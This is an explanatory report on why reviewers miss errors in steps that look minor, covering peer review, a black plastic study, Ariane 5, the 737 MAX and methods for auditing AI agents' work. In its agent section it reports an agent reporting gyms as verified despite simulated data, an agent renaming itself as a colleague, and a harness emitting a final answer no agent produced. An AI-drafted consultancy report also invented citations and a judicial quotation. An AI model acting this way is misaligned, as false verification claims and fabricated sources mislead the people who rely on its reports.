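Reviewers stopping after one fatal flaw can't explain all the misses. The error that Schroter and colleagues' reviewers found most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, which can make the whole comparison unfair. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers reported it, but fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject them did, though they had no reason to stop early. Short training courses made little difference.

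Reviewers are also less critical of results they welcome. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) describes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers each received one of two versions of the same trial, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Those who received the version in which it had worked found fewer errors and rated the methods higher. The well-fitting plots in Schwartz's project may have had a similar effect.

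### A multiplication error in a study of black plastic

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024) tested household products for flame retardants in *From e-waste to living space*. They suspected that manufacturers were making black kitchen utensils and toys from recycled electronics. Their argument about health risk went roughly as follows:

1. Of 203 black plastic products, 20 contained enough bromine to justify further tests, and 17 of those 20 contained flame retardants.
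2. A person who cooks with contaminated utensils could take in about 34,700 nanograms a day of one flame retardant, BDE-209.
3. The US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily amount it considers unlikely to cause harm, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight.
4. For an adult who weighs 60 kilograms, this comes to 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 nanograms a day.
5. The estimated intake is therefore close to the reference dose.

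The correct answer in step 4 is 420,000. The estimated intake was about 8% of the reference dose, not 83%.

News outlets had already told people to throw out their black spatulas when Joe Schwarcz, a chemist at McGill University in Montreal, noticed a tenfold error in the black plastic study. The journal published a correction in December 2024, in which Liu and colleagues stated that the error "does not affect the overall conclusion of the paper". Mole (2024), in *Huge math error corrected in black plastic study*, doubted that an error of that size could leave a paper's message unchanged.

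Each side has a point because, as with the battery's weight, the importance of the step depends on what the reader wants to know. The paper's main conclusion, that recycling spreads flame retardants from old electronics into household goods, depends on step 1 and is unaffected by the multiplication. But the claim that cooks might be taking in nearly as much BDE-209 as the agency considers safe depended on step 4, and correcting the multiplication shows that step 5 is false. Someone deciding whether to replace a spatula probably cares more about step 5 than about where the plastic came from.

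A chemistry referee would naturally concentrate on the measurements and treat 7,000 × 60 as routine. By the search formula, the multiplication still seems worth checking, because redoing it takes only a few seconds.

### Invented references in a report for the Australian government

In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department paid about 440,000 Australian dollars for the review and published it in July. Deloitte reported that the software had defects and that the department couldn't properly trace the rules to the law.

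Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious of a Deloitte report because it cited a book that a colleague had never written. He found other references to works that don't exist, and a made-up quotation from a judge in a case about "robodebt", an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments. Deloitte issued a corrected version in October and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version removed the quotation and cut the reference list from 141 entries to 127. It also disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the report, though the company didn't say that AI had caused the errors.

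Deloitte said the corrections didn't affect the report's findings or recommendations, and the department said the substance was unchanged. This is plausible for the references, because the main findings were about software and documents that Deloitte had examined directly, and deleting a book from the reference list doesn't undermine them. Rudge himself told *The Guardian* that he hesitated to call the whole report illegitimate, because its conclusions agreed with other evidence.

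He made two objections that are harder to dismiss. He considered the quotation more serious than the references because it misstated the law to a government that relied on the report. A mistake about what a court decided can change the conclusions of a review of whether a system complies with the law, even if the recommendations in this case didn't depend on it.

Rudge also objected to how Deloitte had replaced the references. In some places, it had replaced a single invented source with several real ones. Rudge took this as a sign that the original claim hadn't been based on any particular evidence. If so, Deloitte could truthfully say that nothing depended on the false reference, but readers still wouldn't know why it had made the claim.

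According to the corrected version, Deloitte had used GPT-4o to help work out whether the software's code matched its requirements. The findings depended much more on this step than on the reference list. A reader could discover that the book was missing with a library search, but would need access to the department's code and documents to check the analysis. Rudge argued that people couldn't trust the recommendations when Deloitte hadn't disclosed the method behind them. His argument is a reason to check the analysis, but it doesn't show that the analysis was wrong.

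The following June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…* that KPMG, another large consultancy, had a problem similar to Deloitte's.

### How common invented citations have become

One of the largest audits, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and preprints. It conservatively estimated that the papers and preprints from 2025 contained 146,932 citations of works that don't exist. These citations were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, and journals removed only a fraction of them before publication.

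In May 2026, *The Lancet* published an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. Invented citations rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. Topaz told Lin (林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*) that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit.

Papers about AI have the same problem. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses a scan by GPTZero, which sells AI-detection tools. The scan found 100 invented citations in 53 of 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. That is about 207 invented citations per 10,000 papers, nearly four times the biomedical rate, but the two audits used different methods. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented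 citations at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent one, EMNLP 2025.

The number of invented references was still rising in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 at that year's main US conference on computing education, up from 3 in 2025. In late November, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". That could well be right, since a program can look up every reference in a paper before publication, but the audits above were done too early to show a decline.

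### Harmless clutter or a warning sign

The NeurIPS organisers responded to the scan by noting that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Many citations only acknowledge earlier work, and some "invented" ones are close to real references. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and venue belong to a real paper but all the authors are wrong. A reader could still find that paper and check whether it supports the claim.

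Citations matter much more in a review article, where the cited studies are the evidence. In the biomedical audit, reviews had 16.7 invented citations per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other articles. Topaz attributes the difference partly to reviews' longer reference lists, so a given citation in a review may be no more likely to be false. But a false citation in a review can do more harm, because guidelines for doctors draw on reviews.

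An invented citation might also be a sign that the authors didn't check other things. At the least, nobody looked up that reference and corrected it. How strong a sign it is depends on how often careful authors make the same mistake. Suppose 10% of authors don't check their AI-drafted text, and 20% of their papers contain an invented citation. If only 0.5% of other authors' papers contain one, 82% of the papers with an invented citation come from authors who didn't check. If 5% of other authors' papers contain one, that share drops to 31%.

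Careful people sometimes miss an invented reference. Topaz began his audit after an AI tool inserted one into his own article. He studies AI, knew about the risk and had checked all the citations, but he missed the false one, which the journal's editor later questioned.

There is evidence that one invented citation is a sign of others. If the 100 invented citations in NeurIPS papers had been scattered at random over the 4,841 papers, about 99 papers would have had at least one, but only 53 did. Topaz's team found a cancer paper in which 18 of the 30 references they checked were invented, and 11 papers, all with the same two authors, that had 15 invented references between them. A reviewer who finds one invented citation therefore has good reason to check the rest of the list.

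None of this shows that the calculations in those papers are worse. Running a checker like the one in *To Err Is Human* on similar papers with and without invented citations would test this directly, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

The closest evidence concerns a different kind of small mistake, discrepancies in reports of medical trials. A discrepancy is a pair of statements that can't both be true, such as two different totals for the same group of patients. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* (Cole, Nowbar and colleagues, 2015) compared 50 retracted trial reports, each with an unretracted report from the same journal. Three scientists who didn't know which reports had been retracted found 348 discrepancies in the retracted reports and 131 in the others.

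Small contradictions can therefore be a sign of serious trouble, though the cause may be made-up data rather than careless checking. Journals often retract trials for fabrication, and made-up numbers are hard to keep consistent. But the unretracted reports also had 131 discrepancies, so many papers with such mistakes stay in print, and a single discrepancy is a reason to look further rather than dismiss a paper.

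Few readers notice the mistakes in a published paper. An editorial summarised in the NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites a study in which 260 readers of a trial report missed 95% of its 39 discrepancies.

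## Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX: minor parts whose role changed

The battery's weight became important only after the technician had approved the draft. Official investigators have documented similar changes in a part's importance in the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. People did all the engineering and reviewing in both cases, without AI. The cases are useful here because investigators could examine the designs and the records behind them, and could often establish why people had considered a part minor.

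### The conversion that overflowed

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a single conversion in the software of the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The software converted a 64-bit number to a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal speed, and about 37 seconds after ignition it became too large to convert.

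The engineers had analysed every operation that might fail in this way and found seven variables at risk. They wanted to use no more than 80% of the computer's capacity, so they protected only four. They reasoned that each of the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had a physical limit or had a large margin of safety.

The unit and its software were nearly the same as on Ariane 4, where this reasoning was correct. But Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory, and its horizontal speed increased five times as fast. If the horizontal bias rose in proportion, any value above about 6,550 on Ariane 4 would have overflowed on Ariane 5, so even a fourfold safety margin would have been too small. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, and the investigators found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected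 variables.

The conversion didn't need to be running. It was part of a function that aligns the unit before launch and produces meaningless results once the rocket leaves the ground. On Ariane 4, the function continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in its last few seconds, the launch team could restart it without repeating the alignment, which takes at least 45 minutes. This was useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets would match, presumably because they were reluctant to change software that worked. It therefore ran for about the first 40 seconds of Ariane 5's flight.

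A dependency graph like the one for the battery would have shown no arrow leaving this function after lift-off, so a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that an error there would affect nothing else. But the function shared a computer with the software that tracked the rocket's orientation, and the specification required that computer to shut down after any such error. The designers had been thinking of random hardware faults, for which switching to a spare makes sense. The spare ran the same software and had already failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke apart.

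External reviewers had little chance of questioning the decision to leave the variable unprotected. The source code did not refer directly to the reasons for it, and the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered the assumption behind it "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review" because of the amount of documentation.

### The hazard rating of MCAS

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and these engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. It relied on one angle sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor's reading was far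 too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Aircraft manufacturers rate possible malfunctions as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains that this rating determines the safety requirements for equipment, pilots' procedures and training. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as "major", meaning that it could reduce control of the aircraft or increase the pilots' workload. Only a "hazardous" or "catastrophic" rating required Boeing to analyse in detail how each component might fail and which failures could combine to cause an accident. A "major" rating also did not require a second sensor. In the search formula, the rating was an estimate of the loss L, and it limited how closely anyone had to examine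 MCAS from then on.

In March 2016, a year before the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing changed MCAS because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed.

| | Original design | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest tail movement | 0.6° | 2.5° |
| Speeds at which MCAS could act | High only | High and low |
| What triggered it | Steep angle of attack and high G-force | Steep angle of attack |
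| Hazard rating | Major | Major |

Air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the angles somewhat overstate how much stronger MCAS became. But the original version also needed a high G-force to activate, so a faulty angle sensor alone might not have set it off. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the new limit allowed far more tail movement than the original safety assessment specified.

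According to the NTSB, pilots evaluated the hazard again in a simulator after the change, and Boeing kept the same rating. But the Indonesian investigators found that these tests had only gone up to the old limit of 0.6°. The tests also didn't simulate a faulty sensor, which on the real flights set off a stall warning and several other alerts at the same time.

The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing assumed they would recognise the problem within four seconds. When MCAS first activated on the Lion Air flight that crashed, the captain pulled back on the controls in under two seconds. But MCAS moved the tail for 10 seconds before he used the switches that could reverse the movement.

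Many of the officials who could have demanded a new review didn't know there was a reason for one. According to The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*, Boeing revised its hazard assessment after the change but didn't submit the new version to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The revised assessment classed an unwanted activation of MCAS as catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react. The FAA's test pilots knew that MCAS had become stronger, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment didn't, and recommended letting Boeing take over its approval.

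*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that two senior managers approved the new version of MCAS at 8:00 a.m. on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 a.m., Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official who agreed was still thinking of the original design. The committee couldn't determine whether the chief technical pilot knew about the change. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly informed regulators that MCAS now worked at low speeds.

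Cost was another reason MCAS got so little attention. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting it as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact", and decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) reports that an international panel of regulators found that the documents submitted to the FAA didn't evaluate MCAS as a complete function. Because Boeing employees chose their description deliberately, the case is only partly comparable to a reviewer honestly misjudging which steps matter.

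The original rating may also have been too low. In a simulator in 2012, more than three years before the change made MCAS more dangerous, a Boeing test pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and considered the result "catastrophic". This was evidence against Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions.

### Four ways a part becomes load-bearing

The range of a part's inputs can change, as it did for the conversion on Ariane 5. The code worked for the values that Ariane 4 produced but failed on the larger values from Ariane 5.

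A part can also gain authority, meaning it can do more or act in more situations. MCAS gained both kinds when Boeing raised its limit from 0.6° to 2.5° and let it act at low speeds. Boeing's earlier version, on the KC-46 military tanker, was more restricted. It used at least two sensors, moved the tail only once per activation, and let pilots stop it by pulling back on the stick. Anyone who judged the airliner's MCAS by the tanker's would have underestimated what it could do.

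People may find a new use for a part's output, as the contractor did with the battery's weight. On the 737 MAX, the angle sensor's reading affected the stall warning and the airspeed and altitude displays. A wrong reading could mislead the pilots, and once Boeing connected MCAS to the sensor, it could also move the tail. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which ground equipment, birds or other causes damaged such sensors on US aircraft.

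Finally, a neglected part, such as test code, can be the check that people rely on to find errors in other parts. Ariane 5's engineers ran many simulations of complete flights, but they replaced the two inertial reference units with software imitations. They had valid technical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating precise enough signals for the real units. The imitations evidently didn't reproduce the overflow, so the simulations didn't reveal it. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that including the real system could have exposed the failure.

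The 737 MAX was supposed to display a message in the cockpit when its two angle sensors disagreed by more than 10° for more than 10 seconds. By mistake, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional angle display, which Lion Air had declined. Boeing discovered this after the MAX entered service, decided it wasn't a safety problem, and planned to fix it in the next update of the display software. On the Lion Air aircraft, the sensors disagreed by about 21°. The Indonesian investigators concluded that the message would probably have led maintenance engineers to the faulty sensor before the aircraft's last flight.

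Only MCAS's gain in authority changed the part itself. A reviewer who read just the altered lines, as code reviewers often do, could have noticed the new limit on MCAS. The same reviewer would have missed the problem with Ariane's conversion, because that code was unchanged and the important difference was in the rocket's path.

### Errors in long runs by AI agents

An AI agent on a long task builds on its own earlier results, so an early mistake has many chances to become important. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and then spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question.

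To find out where such errors begin, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, most of them attempts to answer questions, of systems in which several AI agents work together. For each run, a separate instance of Claude read the complete record and identified the earliest error that led to the failure. It also noted what happened to the error afterwards and whether anything in the record contradicted it.

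| What happened in the run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agents kept and reused a wrong belief, plan or other result | 74 of 95 |
| Evidence against the error appeared before the failure | 68 of 95 |
| An agent acted on that evidence | 7 of 68 |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 of 95 |
| Agents responded and fully removed the error | 0 of 95 |

In the 88 runs where its timing could be measured, the error entered a median of 18% of the way through. The visible failure typically came after a further two thirds of the run. Even when agents noticed a problem, they tended to change their next action but keep the belief that had caused it. For example, they might notice that they were going in circles and make a new plan, then end up in a different loop.

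People had already labelled the "decisive" mistake in each of these 88 runs, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude placed the original error earlier in 37 runs, usually because the plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. It chose the same step in 40 runs and a later one in 11. The 37 runs aren't necessarily human mistakes, because the decisive step isn't always where the error began. But they suggest that someone looking for the step that decided the outcome can easily pick one that only acted on an earlier error.

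Reuse fits these runs best of the four ways a part becomes load-bearing, though only loosely. The contractor found an unexpected use for the battery's weight, whereas an agent writes a plan intending to use it. Many of the agents' errors were probably in steps that were load-bearing from the start. The study doesn't record whether a reviewer would have judged those steps minor.

In 44 of the 95 runs, an agent also verified something incorrectly. One agent noticed that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

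One of the two collections of runs contained a problem similar to Ariane's misread diagnostic data. The collection included 58 runs by a hand-built system. In 25 of them, a content filter stopped the model coordinating the agents, and the surrounding program printed a "final answer" that no agent had produced. Human labelers blamed one of the other agents in 21 of those 25 runs.

The study provides little evidence about shifting inputs or growing authority. Its categories don't separate an input outside the expected range from other causes of error, and in 92 runs the agents did nothing that affected a shared or outside system.

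The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents correct an early error or succeed despite one. Wang and colleagues also haven't checked Claude's judgements against human annotations of the same runs. The two collections date from 2025, so current agents may well fail in different ways.

### What hindsight leaves out

Accident investigators also start from a failure and work backwards. Suppose 1,000 projects each have 1,000 parts that reviewers judged minor, and one of those million parts destroys its project. Investigators will trace the disaster to that part, but the reviewers were right about the other 999,999. Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX can therefore show how a minor part becomes dangerous, but not how often this happens.

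Ariane's engineers left three variables unprotected for similar reasons, and only one of them overflowed. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board acknowledged that reviews in a programme this large resolve thousands of problems, and that such design errors are hard to detect. The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX involved 91 certification plans and 88 papers on particular features, none of them specifically about MCAS. We would need to know how many other functions changed late, kept their ratings and caused no trouble to estimate how risky it was to leave MCAS's rating unchanged. Investigators had no reason to count these functions.

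Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this concern "remarkably prophetic". In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept working against his attempts to adjust the tail. An engineer asked whether this was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that it probably wasn't, although a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the tail badly out of position. Engineers presumably ask many such questions about a new aircraft, and most of the reassuring answers are probably right.

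Boeing's experts had also discussed repeated activation caused by a faulty sensor and decided that pilots could handle it with familiar techniques. They considered the right problem but misjudged it, like the students who opened every necessary reading and still accepted a wrong diagnosis.

Engineers had also analysed the conversion on Ariane 5, and project partners at several levels had agreed to leave it unprotected. A more careful reading of the code would have revealed the problem only if the reader also had Ariane 5's trajectory and thought to compare the two.

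## Review methods that reach the unchecked steps

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to help much, so researchers and engineers have tried organising review differently. Some methods point reviewers to steps they would otherwise skip, and under others, reviewers no longer choose which steps to check.

### Listing what an agent assumed

The record of an AI agent's work can be as hard to review as a long draft. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies on how to present such a record. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser.

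The researchers first watched people use the existing interface, which shows every action with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The whole calculation depended on that ticket price, though it is easy to take for a routine step. Only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of them reached the right answer.

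They then tested three shorter summaries: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a paragraph with links to the evidence, and a specification listing what a correct answer requires and what the agent assumed. Participants recognised 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked paragraph and 15 of 23 with the specification. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and the specification took the longest to review. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it shows that the agent's plan made sense, but not whether the agent carried it out correctly.

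For the last study, the researchers built an interface around the specification and linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old interface for four and the new one for the other four.

| | Old interface | New interface | Effect (Hedges' g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
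| Seconds taken when people spotted a wrong answer | 271 | 230 | −0.65 |
| Confidence out of 7 when they missed one | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. The time saving of −0.65 applies only when people correctly rejected a wrong answer. Its 95% interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so there may have been no saving. Across all tasks, the effect was −0.29, or about 12 seconds.

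The paper's averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two extra correct verdicts came from fewer rejections of correct answers. The list of assumptions therefore didn't help these participants catch more errors, and it may have made them more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

The check marks beside the requirements may be part of the cause. They were based on the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a green check mark. Participants also still chose what to verify. Nine of the 12 checked parts with a clear right answer, such as the arithmetic, and participants often missed errors elsewhere.

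### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a tool so that people must reason about a decision before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but in a quarter of the meals it had failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient.

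Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose an answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
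| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong, but people working alone still did much better on those meals. The overall score barely changed. Since three quarters of the AI's suggestions were right, the averages imply that forcing reduced people's accuracy on meals where the AI was right from roughly 72% to 67%. The extra doubt seems to have made them reject some good advice too. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

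The three ways of forcing people to think had similar effects, so there is no sign that deciding first works better than waiting. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation after making their own decision. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool, and some of the time they saw its findings only after making a provisional decision. In those cases they agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. This gives reason to expect that holding back an automated code review would make people more independent of it, as Tufano and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4's reviews might suggest. Nobody seems to have tested on code whether they would also find more bugs.

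Cognitive forcing can also direct reviewers' attention to the wrong step. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Three of the five plans had an error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group answered questions about what the plan assumed. Another picked the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

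The group that picked the most critical step accepted flawed work most often, and the group that examined assumptions accepted it least often. These two groups differed by a statistically significant amount, but neither differed significantly from the control group. The abstract's statement that examining assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore stronger than the results support. A later analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, links examining assumptions to less accurate feedback. But that analysis also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on flawed plans, so the researchers may have accidentally set it up to predict wrong answers instead of right ones.

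Picking the critical step could plausibly do harm, though this experiment can't establish it. The exercise asks people to rely on their sense of what matters, and they can't pick a step that is missing.

### Reading in order of importance

There is also a good case for concentrating reviewers' attention rather than spreading it more widely, as the methods above do. In *usage-based reading*, someone lists the ways people will use a system and ranks them by importance. Reviewers then follow each use through the design document, starting with the most important. In experiments with students in the early 2000s, Thelin, Runeson and Wohlin found that reviewers using this method detected more of the faults most critical to users than reviewers using a checklist did, and detected them faster.

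This agrees with the search formula. It also improves on asking reviewers which steps look important, because it makes them think about how people will use the result. In the battery example, "keep the vaccines cold through a ten-hour power cut" leads the reviewer to steps 1 to 7. If anyone had listed "install the battery", the reviewer would also have had a reason to check its weight.

Reviewers can't rank a use they haven't thought of, and ranking makes them pay even less attention to the parts it leaves out. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) describes code inspectors who read about 630 lines an hour, more than the literature recommends, partly because their checklists directed them to certain parts of the code and they read the rest faster.

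A team can also revise its ranking as it learns where the errors are. *Using Early Quality Assurance Metrics to Focus Testing Activities* (2013) proposes using the defects that inspectors find to decide which parts of a program to test most. But in its two case studies, the researchers worked out the possible savings only after testing was over.

### Checking some steps at random

An *audit sample* is a set of steps that a reviewer picks at random and checks fully, however unimportant they look. Suppose a draft has 60 unchecked steps, three of them wrong, and the reviewer samples 15. The chance of picking none of the wrong ones is

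(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 41%,

so the sample includes at least one error 59% of the time. A sample of 30 would include one 88% of the time.

If a reviewer checks k random steps and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. This is because, if a share p of steps is wrong, the chance that all k are correct is (1 − p)^k, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/k. The figure of 352 clean drafts in Lijo's example comes from the same calculation, since 3/352 is about 0.85%.

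The limit isn't very reassuring for small samples. Fifteen clean steps put the error rate below about 20%. A more exact calculation for a draft with 60 unchecked steps rules out ten or more errors but not nine. Both figures assume that the reviewer recognises every error in the sample. If the reviewer catches only half, as the programmers judging AI-written assertions did, the limit doubles to 6/k.

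Teams can learn more from audit samples by pooling them. A team that checks 15 random steps in each of 20 similar drafts and finds no errors has 300 clean steps, which puts the error rate below about 1%. Pooling works only while the model and the kind of task stay the same.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) sorted 2,870 proposed changes to software projects by whether an AI had helped write them. They relied on explicit signs such as an AI tool's signature, then checked 150 randomly chosen changes by hand and found three misclassified. The error rate in the sample was therefore 2%, and the true rate is probably below about 5%. The audit was much quicker than rechecking all 2,870 changes, but it couldn't detect AI use that had left no trace.

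Random sampling isn't a very efficient way to remove errors. In the 20-step example, a check that catches 80% of errors in one randomly chosen routine step reduces the expected loss by 0.24% of a full loss. Spending the same time again on a central step reduces it by 0.8%, over three times as much. These figures assume that the reviewer is right about how often routine steps are wrong and how often those errors matter. Random samples are mainly useful for testing the assumed error rate. If 15 sampled routine steps contain three errors, a reviewer who assumed a 3% error rate should check more routine steps.

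A random check can also catch an error before anyone knows that it matters. The technician had no reason to look up the battery's weight, but if he or she had picked one of the five neglected steps at random, there would have been a one-in-five chance of checking it.

### Planting errors

A team can insert known errors into a draft and see how many its reviewers find. If the reviewers find six of ten planted errors and nine real ones, they are catching about 60%, which suggests the draft had about 15 real errors, of which about six remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the planted errors are easier to find than the real ones. People may well plant the kinds of errors they already know to look for.

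Planted errors can also keep reviewers alert. Airport X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and then notifies the screener that the weapon was artificial. Screeners therefore see far more weapons than passengers carry, and they get immediate feedback.

The best evidence for the idea comes from laboratory experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for weapons in X-ray images of bags. Several attempts to stop people missing rare weapons failed. The researchers succeeded when they interrupted the task with short periods in which weapons were common and participants got full feedback. Participants kept reporting weapons more readily after weapons became rare again and the feedback stopped.

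The signal detection formula gives a rough idea of the tradeoff in planting errors. Suppose a reviewer with d = 2 considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad and has 1,000 steps to check, 20 of them wrong. With the best threshold for that error rate, the reviewer misses about 17 of the 20. A colleague could raise the share of wrong steps to 10% by planting 89 more. If the reviewer then adjusted the threshold to the new rate, they would miss about 11 of the original 20. But they would also object to about 18 correct steps instead of two, and someone would have to make 89 believable errors and remove them afterwards.

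Planting errors only in routine steps would at least measure how often reviewers check those steps. The planted errors should also be of several kinds, as the experiments on diagnostic aids suggested.

### Having a machine check every step

An AI model can read parts of a submission that people rarely open, but people still have to verify what it finds, sometimes in material they don't know well. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In one case, an AI reviewer found a delay in a paper's code that seemed to rule out the high-frequency wireless transmission the paper reported. The scientist assessing the review remarked, "Human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". Another scientist thought an AI reviewer's criticism was probably right but hadn't read all the code, so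 didn't know whether the authors had dealt with the problem elsewhere.

#### Proofs

Barkallah and colleagues tested their method of rewriting a proof as separate blocks on three collections. On AI-written solutions to competition problems, both their method and an ordinary AI checker found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but theirs raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof. On research papers, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors that the papers' authors had later acknowledged, even after eight runs. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may have been real, since the authors had listed only the mistakes they knew about.

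The AI-written proofs from the First Proof project allow a fairer count of false alarms, because mathematicians had refereed every proof. A single run of the new method found 66% of the errors the referees had identified, and 77% of its reports matched one of those errors. The ordinary checker found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its reports matched one. More runs of the new method raised the percentage of errors found only to 71%, so it seems to miss the same errors repeatedly.

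A stricter rule is to accept a proof only if the checker can fill in the details of every step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this rule on 21 First Proof solutions. The checker rejected all 10 flawed proofs but also 3 of the 11 valid ones. In two of those three, it objected that a certain matrix could have zeros on its diagonal, though specialists assume it has none.

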